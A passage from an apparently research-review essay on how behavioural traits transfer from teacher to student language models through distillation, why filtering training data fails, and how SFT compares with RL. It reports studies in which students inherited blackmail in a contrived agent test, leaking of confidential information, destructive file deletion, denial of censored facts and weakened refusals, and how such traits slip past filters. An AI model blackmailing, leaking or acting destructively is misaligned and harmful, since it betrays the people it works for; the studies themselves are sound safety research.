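| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
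| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

With the Qwen3 teachers, all three students moved towards whichever teacher they had imitated, and they mostly also got better at the task. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on unseen science questions rose from 37% to between 55% and 58%. In one test, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by using faster routes that carry a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. The Granite student that imitated the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, and the one that imitated the harm-avoiding teacher refused them. Both listed much the same pros and cons.

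Learning from the unmodified teacher, Qwen3-32B, made every student more harm-avoiding. The harm-accepting teacher mostly cancelled this improvement, but its Granite and Ministral students still ended up slightly more harm-avoiding than they started.

The Mistral teachers had a much weaker effect, with almost none on Granite. The two sets of teachers differed in their original harm avoidance, but the contrast between harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers was almost as large in the Mistral family (27 points) as in the Qwen family (31 points). Ministral's gap was only 6 points even though it comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers, so family resemblance doesn't explain the weaker effect either. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause.

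The effect was also fairly narrow. Students of different teachers did not differ consistently in how often they complied with plainly harmful requests. Tang and Yen had changed how the teachers weighed harm against other goals but not how often they refused, and the students resembled their teachers in both respects.

### Two per cent of the tokens

Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, like those in Schrodi and colleagues' number lists, to find out what in a correct physics answer could carry an attitude toward harm. At about 2% of positions, the teacher that wrote the answer ranked the token it wrote first, while the other teacher, given the same preceding text, ranked a different token first.

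They then trained new students on the same answers but left those positions out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of other positions, chosen at random.

| Student | Gap with nothing left out | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Accuracy on unseen questions didn't change significantly, so a small share of the tokens accounted for much of the difference in attitude but little of the skill.

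The evidence that masking reduced the gap is stronger for Granite than for Qwen2.5. Tang and Yen retrained the unmasked students with two more random seeds, and Qwen2.5's gap was 18.7 and 23.2 points. Its masked gap of 19.6 falls between these, so a change of seed alone could produce it. Granite's gap with the new seeds was 18.6 and 16.7 points, well above its masked gap of 9.5. Masking left some of the effect in both students, whereas it largely stopped transfer through number lists.

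No word about harm or safety appears among either teacher's forty most frequent divergence tokens. The words on which the teachers differ most sharply also seem unrelated to harm: "spread", "how", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. But most of them occur, in some form, in the sentence endings used to train the teachers. The harm-accepting endings include treating "spread" harm as lighter and "rounding" a risk down, while one harm-avoiding ending is to "hold" a change. Training on 22 sentences for up to 30 passes seems to have changed the teachers' vocabulary, even in their science answers. It remains unexplained how the word "spread" in a physics solution could change another model's decisions about pedestrians.

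Harm avoidance still passed to the students after the answers were paraphrased. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students rewrite all the answers, then trained every student on every rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than its counterpart. The gap was 26.5 points when Granite rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5, but only 3.7 when Ministral rewrote them for itself.

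However, this rewriting was mild. Qwen2.5's paraphrases kept over 90% of the words from the original divergence positions, and about 65% were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% for randomly chosen words. A rewriter that changed more of the wording might remove more of the effect.

A model that rewrites the training answers also passes on its own traits. After training on the unmodified teacher's answers as paraphrased by Ministral, Qwen2.5 avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training. When Granite paraphrased the same answers, Qwen2.5 avoided harm 18.6 points more often. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning rewritten by the teacher gave the student stronger versions of the teacher's traits and lowered its accuracy on hard science questions.

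### Swapping answers instead of deleting them

Tang and Yen built their teachers to have opposite traits. In work published in June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead studied traits that had arisen in Gemini unintentionally. Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 when it reads a document with that date, which the team calls date confusion. It expresses distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong. It also resorts to blackmail in a contrived test where an AI agent at a company learns of an affair it could use as leverage.

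Filtering Gemini's SFT data worked surprisingly badly, and the team considered seven possible reasons. The filter might miss mild versions of the trait, or the data might contain hidden signals of the kind found in subliminal learning. The model might use pretraining text about Gemini, or the SFT data alone, to infer what sort of assistant would write the remaining answers, and then take on the rest of that character. The prompts might not cover the situations where the trait appears, or some prompts might cause odd generalisation whatever answer follows them. Pretraining might also have fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would change it.

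To separate these explanations, the team kept the prompts fixed and changed the model that answered them. It took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model. One version of the dataset kept the original answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and another used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team trained the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset.

The student showed date confusion and blackmailed when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely did neither when trained on the original answers. Pretraining and prompts were the same in both cases, so neither alone could explain the difference. When students were trained on answers from two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, their scores also moved in the direction of their teacher's. However, the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

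The team then looked for the prompts responsible. It suspected the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date for date confusion, and the 540 where an answer involved role-play for blackmail. For each set it tried several mixtures:

| Answers to the suspected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Original | Yes |
| Original | Gemini's | No |
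| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

Gemini's answers to 5% to 7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers removed it, but deleting them had almost no effect.

This pattern is clearer for date confusion than for blackmail. None of the other sets the team tried had an unexpected effect on date confusion, but nearly all of them affected blackmail. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts in which a model had refused a request, under 1% of the data, made blackmail more common. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that many kinds of answer can pass on this readiness. A student might also blackmail less because it fails to notice the opportunity. The student trained on the original answers did notice it slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

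Negative emotion was an exception to the pattern. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and with Olmo's prompts the choice of teacher made little difference. Gemini's prompts may have lacked situations that teach a calmer response, or they may have drawn out frustrated answers that the student then imitated. The team hadn't yet tested either explanation.

### A replication with open models

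Few people can rerun Gemini's training, so a 2026 replication used openly available models and 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. To test blackmail, it used Gemma 4 31B as the teacher, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had already been trained for chat.

| Training data | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
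| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with the role-play answers replaced by Qwen3.5-9B's | 8.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B, which supplied the replacement answers, blackmails in about 2% of runs. The result closely matches Google DeepMind's, although the teacher was different and the student came from a different company.

Blackmail didn't transfer to every student. The pretrained-only Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after the same kind of training, and in one run it dismissed the emails about the affair as a personal matter. Llama-3.2-3B reached at most 3%, but it was too small to handle the scenario coherently, so its low rate is weak evidence about its dispositions. The researcher tried Nemotron after the attempt with Qwen failed, so Nemotron's 26% rate shows that blackmail can transfer, not that it usually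 does.

In a second experiment, the trait was a tendency to deny facts that the Chinese government disputes or suppresses. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts on topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. A language model searched the teacher's 20,000 answers for anything sensitive about China and flagged only four. After training on the remaining answers, Llama-3.2-3B denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before.

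The researcher then added 660 questions about China to the training data. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when the answers came from Qwen and fell to about 5% when they came from a more honest model. A content filter could hardly have done better than it did, because the original data had almost nothing on the topic to delete and lacked answers that showed the student what to do.

### Agents trained on cleaned records

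Filters for agents usually look for harmful actions. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent using tools. Some records included actions such as shutting down another program's process to free resources. Gemini then removed those steps to make a cleaned version. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately on the original records, the cleaned records and several control sets, then measured how often each fine-tuned model leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace.

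| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions from the records made no difference. The cleaned records still raised leaking by 20 points. But the harmless records also raised leaking and account for about 11 of those points, so most of the increase didn't depend on harmful intent in the data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are benign, and the choice of writer also mattered.

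Dixit attributes the remaining 9 points to an intent spread through the whole record, but a simpler possible explanation is that the cleaned data kept visible traces of the original set-up. Gemini cleaned the records under instructions to leave each system prompt unchanged, including its list of the agent's tools. In records written to include harmful actions, that list was supposed to include tools for monitoring resources, while the harmless records had no such requirement. Dixit's main tests also used only one prompt per scenario, so a different wording might change the size of the gap.

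In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) used a stricter filter. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, had it carry out 400 tasks that didn't call for deletion, and discarded every record that contained any of 25 word patterns such as "remov" and "clean". On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

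The filter may have contributed to the transfer. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the teacher's 400 records in the three runs, but at least 397 of the records from control teachers. Such heavy selection can leave a pattern across the dataset that isn't visible in any single record. Dang and colleagues found that using a language model to check records one at a time didn't prevent the transfer either.

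### Why filtering fails

The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) supports the premise, since it found that training examples of the same kind vary in how much misalignment they cause. The open replication used a teacher prone to distress to test whether a stricter filter helps. A first pass deleted every answer that a judge scored at 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion, but the student still averaged 0.68 on the distress test. Combining several judging passes raised the number of deleted answers from 1,011 to 1,988, and almost all the additional ones were very mild. The student's score fell only to 0.63.

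Overlooked mild examples are therefore unlikely to be the main cause in that experiment. But a filter can also miss a different trait that tends to occur with the unwanted one. A search for blackmail won't flag an enthusiastic performance as a pirate, and a search for China won't flag an evasive answer about politics elsewhere. Early follow-up work on the censorship experiment points to general political content as a possible cause. Similarly, data that make a student more willing to play roles can also make it more likely to blackmail, just as commenting increased along with edge-case checks.

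If models infer a character from their training data, that would explain why such traits come together. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that models can make this kind of inference. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which showed a character sabotaging the person who had asked for help. Afterwards, the model often gave harmful advice in ordinary conversations when something triggered the behaviour. But those 100 stories displayed the trait openly, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can infer a trait from data that never display it.

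In the simplest version of this explanation, the student comes to identify as Gemini or Gemma and behaves the way its training data describes those models behaving. The replication tested this by deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as prone to distress. Google DeepMind's results are also evidence against a single "Gemini-like" quality, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes in data. A looser version, in which the student infers several partly independent tendencies, is harder to refute and to distinguish from ordinary generalisation.

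Gaps in the prompts explain best why swapping works and deleting doesn't. Suppose that training on ordinary answers gives a trait a small, steady push of 0.005 through shared weights, and that 5% of the prompts are ones where the trait could show. If the developer deletes those prompts, nothing opposes the push. If the developer instead fills them with answers that lack the trait, each one pushes the student's logit down by $p_S$, so the total push is

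$$0.005 - 0.05\,p_S.$$

The trait stops spreading when the student shows it 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small set of good answers can hold back a trait that comes from the rest of the data, as the 660 questions about China did. Gaps in the data can't be the whole explanation, because something must also push the student toward the trait. The missing role-play prompts alone don't explain why Gemini 3 Flash, with most of its answers from QwQ and R1, started to blackmail.

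Hidden signals are the best-supported source of that push when teacher and student share their starting weights, the case that Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by steering its activations, then trained a copy of the original model on its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They divided the student's loss of safety by the teacher's:

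$$\frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's}}{\text{steered teacher's unsafe rate} - \text{unsteered teacher's}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, the ratio was $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$. Llama-2-7B was more resistant. The student complied with only 5% of harmful requests when its teacher complied with 45%, and the ratio reached 0.32 only when the teacher complied with nearly all of them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) argues more broadly that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait to a student with the same base parameters. The Llama result suggests that the amount of the trait carried over can be too small to matter.

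Hidden signals are a weaker explanation when the teacher and student have different base models. Liu and colleagues found much less transfer between models than within one, and Google DeepMind counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning because its teacher and student started from different weights. Tang and Yen's students also had different weights from their teachers, so whatever they picked up from those few tokens must affect unrelated models in a similar way. That rules out an accident of one model's weights, though faint differences in meaning or tone could still explain it.

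Blocking one route for a hidden signal can reverse its effect. In *A balloon effect* (2026), researchers held constant the number values that had carried a teacher's preference for one animal over another. The students' preferences still depended on which teacher they had learned from, but students of a teacher that favoured ravens now gave more probability to snails, the other animal in the pair.

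## Whether the objective or the data makes the difference

The filters in these experiments all worked on text that a teacher had already written. RL doesn't use the teacher's text, and RL-trained models often do better on unfamiliar tasks than models trained by imitation. But RL differs from imitation in both its objective and its data. It rewards success instead of resemblance to a teacher, and the student writes its own outputs, producing several for each problem and new ones as it improves. If the objective explains the better generalisation, that supports the view that reward selects for the causes of success. If the data explain it, a developer could get the same benefit by imitating better-chosen outputs.

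### Card games and street directions

The best-known evidence that the objective makes the difference comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in the training prompts and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through simulated city streets. Training uses compass commands such as "northeast", and the test uses commands such as "slightly left". Further tests changed only the visual input, using red cards instead of black ones or other cities instead of New York.

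Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.

| What changed in the test | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards described in text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (cards shown as images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction commands (text only) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction commands (with images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
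| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The rows for direction commands give accuracy per step.)

In every row, SFT made the model worse and RL improved it, though RL's gain was only three or four points when the card values changed.

RL also had an advantage unrelated to its objective. After each attempt, the model received feedback from a program on what was wrong and could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed one check per problem, RL raised the score under the new card values by only 0.48 points. With ten checks and the same total computation, it raised the score by 5.99 points. So part of the gain may come from practice at using feedback, which the SFT data didn't provide.

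RL also failed in every run when applied directly to the base model, without imitation first, because the grader couldn't score the model's rambling answers. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rules.

### Fixed prompts and short training

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues studied why SFT fails when the rules change, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban models learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then faced prompts that replaced these with numbers or other symbols. Accuracy under new rules rose briefly during training and then fell to nearly zero, except for one model on the card game.

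To see what the students were doing, the researchers built a fake version of the test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the grader accepted only the old words. The students scored about as well as on ordinary puzzles. They could still solve the puzzles but no longer used the instructions, which had been identical in every training example. The SWE-smith student made much the same mistake when it skipped reproducing bugs because every training report had come with a test.

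Lin and colleagues then gave the four moves new, randomly chosen names in each Sokoban example and varied the values of the face cards. Students trained this way handled unseen commands and values well, and their success in the fake test fell sharply. They still failed on larger puzzles and five-card hands until the demonstrations also included written reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. However, the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so reward had already shaped the demonstrations.

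The fixed prompt also doesn't explain why RL succeeded, since Chu and colleagues' RL runs trained under a single rule too. Perhaps RL changed the model less and preserved its existing tendency to read the rules. In partial support, Lin and colleagues found that keeping an SFT student close to its original behaviour helped with new instructions, though less than varying the prompts did.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) found that such comparisons may also be flawed because the models are trained too little. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 correct maths solutions with long reasoning, written by a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, maths scores had improved a lot, but scores in other subjects had risen little or fallen. Over eight passes, scores in other subjects dipped and then rose above their starting level. Accuracy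 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, went from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%.

The quality of the data mattered as much as the length of training. Training on human-written solutions to the same problems, which often skipped steps, lowered the two scores to 38.4% and 20.4%. Training on reasoning about the number game Countdown raised them to 53.0% and 43.8%, although that reasoning contains no science or programming. This suggests the student learned procedures such as checking and backtracking.

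But the smallest model Ren and colleagues tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved little or got worse with the same maths data and kept writing very long answers. Every model size had the same objective and data, so whether a student learns the procedure or only its appearance also depends on the student model.

Training on correct maths solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying it with phrases like "for educational purposes". Such self-justification appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 67.3% after training on solutions with long reasoning, and 31.0% after training on solutions without it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that a refusal is another obstacle. If so, a trait that helps to cause success in maths also produced unwanted behaviour.

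Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

### Giving imitation as much data as RL

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the data explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on maths and on twelve other benchmarks covering subjects such as science, planning and common sense. GRPO raised the average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

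The first SFT runs used one correct output per problem, either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. With either source, SFT roughly matched RL on maths but scored well below it on the other benchmarks.

RL had seen far more outputs, though, because GRPO samples eight per problem. So Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT datasets in stages. Matching the number of correct outputs that GRPO had sampled for each problem took about 39,000 outputs and brought the student close to RL. Matching the total took about 138,000 outputs, 71% of them wrong, and closed the gap when the RL-trained model had written them. These are the average scores outside maths, where RL reached 43.8:

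| Who wrote the outputs | One correct output per problem | As many outputs as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture contained 30% of Qwen3-14B's outputs at the smaller size and 10% at the larger. It scored 0.6 points more than RL, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. That error doesn't include variation between training runs, because the researchers didn't repeat them. With Qwen3-8B as the student, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. The results support a tie between SFT and RL better than a win for SFT.

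More passes through fewer outputs didn't have the same effect. Three passes over the correct outputs took nearly as much computation as one pass over all 138,000, but the student did worse outside maths. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000, by 59.9% to 46.8% on GPQA Diamond. Their students saw only about 20,000 examples in total, counting repeats, compared with well over 100,000 in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Repetition may help a student that is still learning to reason at length, and new outputs may help more after that.

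Much of RL's original lead came from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The RL-trained model scored 45.7%, but the student trained on one Qwen3-14B output per problem scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the student wasn't giving its answers in a format that could be scored. Without the two tests, most of the gap disappears, with averages of 44.7 for RL, 43.2 for the student of the RL-trained model and 41.7 for the student of Qwen3-14B. The averages for the larger datasets don't show whether the extra outputs improved the students' reasoning or the format of their answers.

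The experiment also doesn't show that reward is unnecessary. Most of the gain from more data depended on outputs from a model already trained with RL, and a student that copies this model closely should reach a similar score. Qwen3-14B is a stronger model, but training on 138,000 of its outputs only brought the student to 36.7. Hou and colleagues infer that a student can learn more from the outputs of a model close to it than from those of a stronger one. So imitation can pass on most of what RL achieved, but this experiment still needed RL to train the model that the student imitated.

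### What failed outputs teach

SFT makes every output in the dataset more likely, including the 98,000 with wrong answers, yet adding these helped. Hou and colleagues had two language models judge the reasoning in samples of 10,000 wrong outputs from each source. One judge rated the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% of them, and the other in 82%. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong outputs with new correct ones, the score fell from 43.7 to 43.4.

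This suggests that a student can also learn from unsuccessful outputs. The copying term pulls the student towards its teacher's habits of reasoning whether or not the answer is right, and a student can learn a sound method from a solution that ends in an arithmetic error. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama student likewise learned backtracking from traces that all reached wrong solutions.

Failures are less useful to imitate when the missing trait caused them. In the coding example, only 18% of the teacher's failed programs check edge cases, compared with 82% of those that pass. A student that imitated only the failures would check edge cases slightly less often than before, when it did so in 20% of its programs. It would also use the stock phrase 70% of the time, just as if it had imitated the successes. So whether failures are worth imitating depends on how much of their reasoning is sound.

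Hou and colleagues think that training on more outputs helps mainly by covering rare problem-solving methods. They had a language model label the methods in each output, which produced 138 categories, such as parity arguments and dynamic programming. A few methods were very common and most were rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and students trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often outside maths and got more questions right with them.

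Part of this pattern results from how coverage was measured. A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large would cover more methods even with the same mix. A controlled test, which trained a student only on outputs that used common methods, gives better evidence. On MMLU-Pro, this student used rare methods 455 times, compared with 550 for a student trained on the full range. Of those uses, 40 were in correct answers, compared with 108 for the full-range student. On MMLU-Pro+, the figures for correct answers were 21 and 84. Rare methods in the training data therefore affect what the student writes, but these counts don't show how much of the overall gain comes from those methods.

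A mathematical model in the same paper shows how RL could have an advantage. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one common in the SFT data and the others rare. Each new test problem can be solved by only one of these answers. An SFT-trained model solves a test problem reliably if the required answer makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training examples for that question. If the share is $1/K$ or less, it succeeds at most half the time. With $K = 1{,}000$, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. RL learns all the answers about equally, because each earns the same reward.

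That last result depends on the student in the model starting out equally likely to give any of the answers. A real student already uses some methods more often than others, and by Brun and Sun's result, rewarding equally successful methods leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. RL would then tend to make a rare method common only if that method succeeded more often than the others.

### Filtered imitation against GRPO

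Another way to isolate the objective is to have both methods learn from the student's own fresh outputs. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this on maths problems in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. In each round, the student generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems. Filtered imitation trained on only the correct answers, while GRPO also used the wrong ones. They also tested a version of filtered imitation that corrects for how much the student has changed since generating the answers and limits the size of each update. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks.

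| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtered imitation | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Filtered imitation, corrected | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

With the same kind of data, plain filtered imitation scored 4.0 and 2.5 points below GRPO, and the corrected version scored less than a point below it. The small gap fits the switch model, in which imitating one's own successes and following the policy gradient start in the same direction.

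Corrected filtered imitation improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. The imitation method's outputs had become less varied, so it was discovering fewer new ways to solve problems. Changing the limits on updates to preserve more variety improved its later progress. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help by keeping the student exploring.

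But not all wrong answers help. In Xiong and colleagues' version of REINFORCE, a wrong answer has a reward of −1, so when the student gets every answer to a problem wrong, training lowers the probability of everything it wrote. Leaving out such problems improved REINFORCE substantially. GRPO already ignores them, and they attribute most of its advantage over REINFORCE to this. They find that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO also does, adds little.

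This fits with Hou and colleagues' finding that imitating failures is useful. If most steps in a wrong answer are sound, making the whole answer less likely also discourages those steps. A comparison with successful answers to the same problem can partly cancel that effect, because the sound steps appear in both. Hou and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who study models that read images and attribute part of RL's advantage to an implicit focus on problems of medium difficulty. That would be an effect of the data, even though the RL algorithm produces it.

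Xiong and colleagues ran all their tests in maths. They found that when the data are similar, the choice of objective makes little difference to success on the subject a model was trained on. Their tests don't show whether this also holds for new kinds of task.

### When judging is easier than producing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why RL should help at all when its reward comes from the same data the student could learn from directly. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use RL to train the student to maximise the reward model's score. Neither the reward model nor the student's own outputs can add information about those choices beyond what is in the data. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the student can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum,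 the two-stage method gives the same result as fitting the student to the choices directly.

One proposed explanation for RL's advantage in practice is that judging an output is often easier than producing one. In coding, for example, it is easier to check whether a function handles an empty list than to write a function that handles every unusual input. Learning a simple judge takes relatively few examples. RL then only has to search the models that some simple judge would rate best, a much smaller set than all possible models. Fitting a model directly to the examples requires searching the whole set, so it needs more data.

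A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this on writing summaries. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained directly on people's choices between summaries produced ones that GPT-4o preferred to human-written summaries 49.7% of the time. The model was then trained further on the best and worst of its own new summaries, as ranked by a reward model trained on the same choices. This further training raised the figure to 59.3%, whereas a second pass over the original choices raised it only to 52.2%.

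If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing one. One test used two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the two methods scored 21.9% and 23.2%. In another test, the reward was the word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. Predicting that reward requires knowing the reference, which would also be enough to write it. Direct training scored 0.354, and the method using fresh outputs scored 0.352.

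These experiments used the same preference loss throughout, so they compare old outputs with fresh, newly ranked ones, not SFT with RL. The explanation for their results also doesn't imply that the judge learns the right thing. If people in the data tended to choose longer answers, a very simple judge could just prefer longer answers. Unlike a learned judge, a test suite gives the student information that wasn't in the original data each time it runs.

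### Matching the teacher while missing the target

A student can also imitate its teacher too closely. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) used three models: an oracle that stands for the true target, a teacher that learns imperfectly from the oracle, and a student that learns from the teacher. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of outputs, it eventually moved further from the oracle while still getting closer to the teacher. They call this *teacher hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking. Generating new outputs during training largely prevented it, and they identify the diversity of the data as the key factor.

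So fresh outputs can stop a student from exploiting its teacher's imperfections on particular examples. But the student is still trained to match the teacher. If the teacher has a habit that the oracle lacks, and shows it on every input, a student that matches the teacher perfectly will have it too.

### A teacher's scores and a task reward

If traits passed on only through the teacher's text, on-policy distillation should stop them, because the student writes all the text.

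Teachers' preferences also passed to students when Tang and Yen used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. One student avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% after training with the harm-avoiding teacher. Another avoided harm in 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps of about seven and nine points are smaller than the 15 to 28 points produced by training on the Qwen3 teachers' written answers, but differences in the amount of training could contribute to that. Feng and colleagues also found that a biased model can pass on its preference by scoring existing answers, so a teacher doesn't need to write the text.

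The switch model shows why. In on-policy distillation, each output's reward is in effect the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. For a single trait, the push on the student's logit works out as

$$\text{push} = p_S(1-p_S)\left[\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} - \log\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}\right].$$

The formula contains no task reward. It is positive whenever the trait is more common in the teacher than in the student, so it acts as another copying term. With the numbers from the coding example, the three methods compare as follows:

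| Trait | RL on test results | On-policy distillation | Filtered imitation of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks edge cases | 0.096 | 0.287 | 0.408 |
| Stock phrase | 0 | 0.274 | 0.396 |

RL and on-policy distillation both train the student on its own outputs, but only distillation pushes it toward the teacher's stock phrase. Training on its own outputs therefore doesn't protect a student from the teacher's habits. The difference comes from what the score measures. RL scores programs with tests, which give the same result with or without the phrase. The teacher's score includes $\log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95$ for a program with the phrase and $\log(0.3/0.9) = -1.10$ for one without it. Removing the phrase lowers the teacher's score, so by the intervention test the phrase is a causal trait whenever the teacher is the grader.

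A task reward does not protect against linked traits or reward hacks, and it does little to reinforce a useful trait that the student rarely shows. If the student checks edge cases in one program out of a thousand, the teacher's scores reinforce checking about twelve times as strongly as the test results do.

The two kinds of score also lead to different end points. On-policy distillation stops changing a trait once the student shows it as often as the teacher, so a student that checks 90% of the time gets a push of −0.16 towards the teacher's 60%. The test results give the same student a push of +0.054, because checking still makes its programs more likely to pass.

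## Ways to pass on the cause without the correlate

Suppose every passing program in a dataset has both edge-case checks and heavy comments, and every failing program lacks both. A reward for checks would then give the same scores as a reward for comments. No training method could identify which trait earned the reward from these programs and scores, even with ten times as many programs of the same kind. To separate a cause from a trait that always accompanies it, a developer has to vary one without the other.

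| What to vary | What to hold fixed | What the comparison can identify |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Problems, grader and student | Habits that one teacher has and another lacks |
| The output text | The problem and the rest of the output | Whether a trait earns reward, or whether a student benefits from training on it |
| The prompt | The outputs | Whether the student shows a trait everywhere or only in the context where it learned it |
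| The student | The training data | Whether a trait transfers only to students with enough capacity or with the teacher's starting weights |
| The reward | Problems and starting model | Which traits spread because of what the grader scores |

Swapping answers, masking or rewriting tokens, and choosing among causal graphs by reward are all comparisons of this kind. Each misses some correlates. For example, comparing two teachers that both use the stock phrase won't show that the phrase is a habit.

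### Training on successes and failures together

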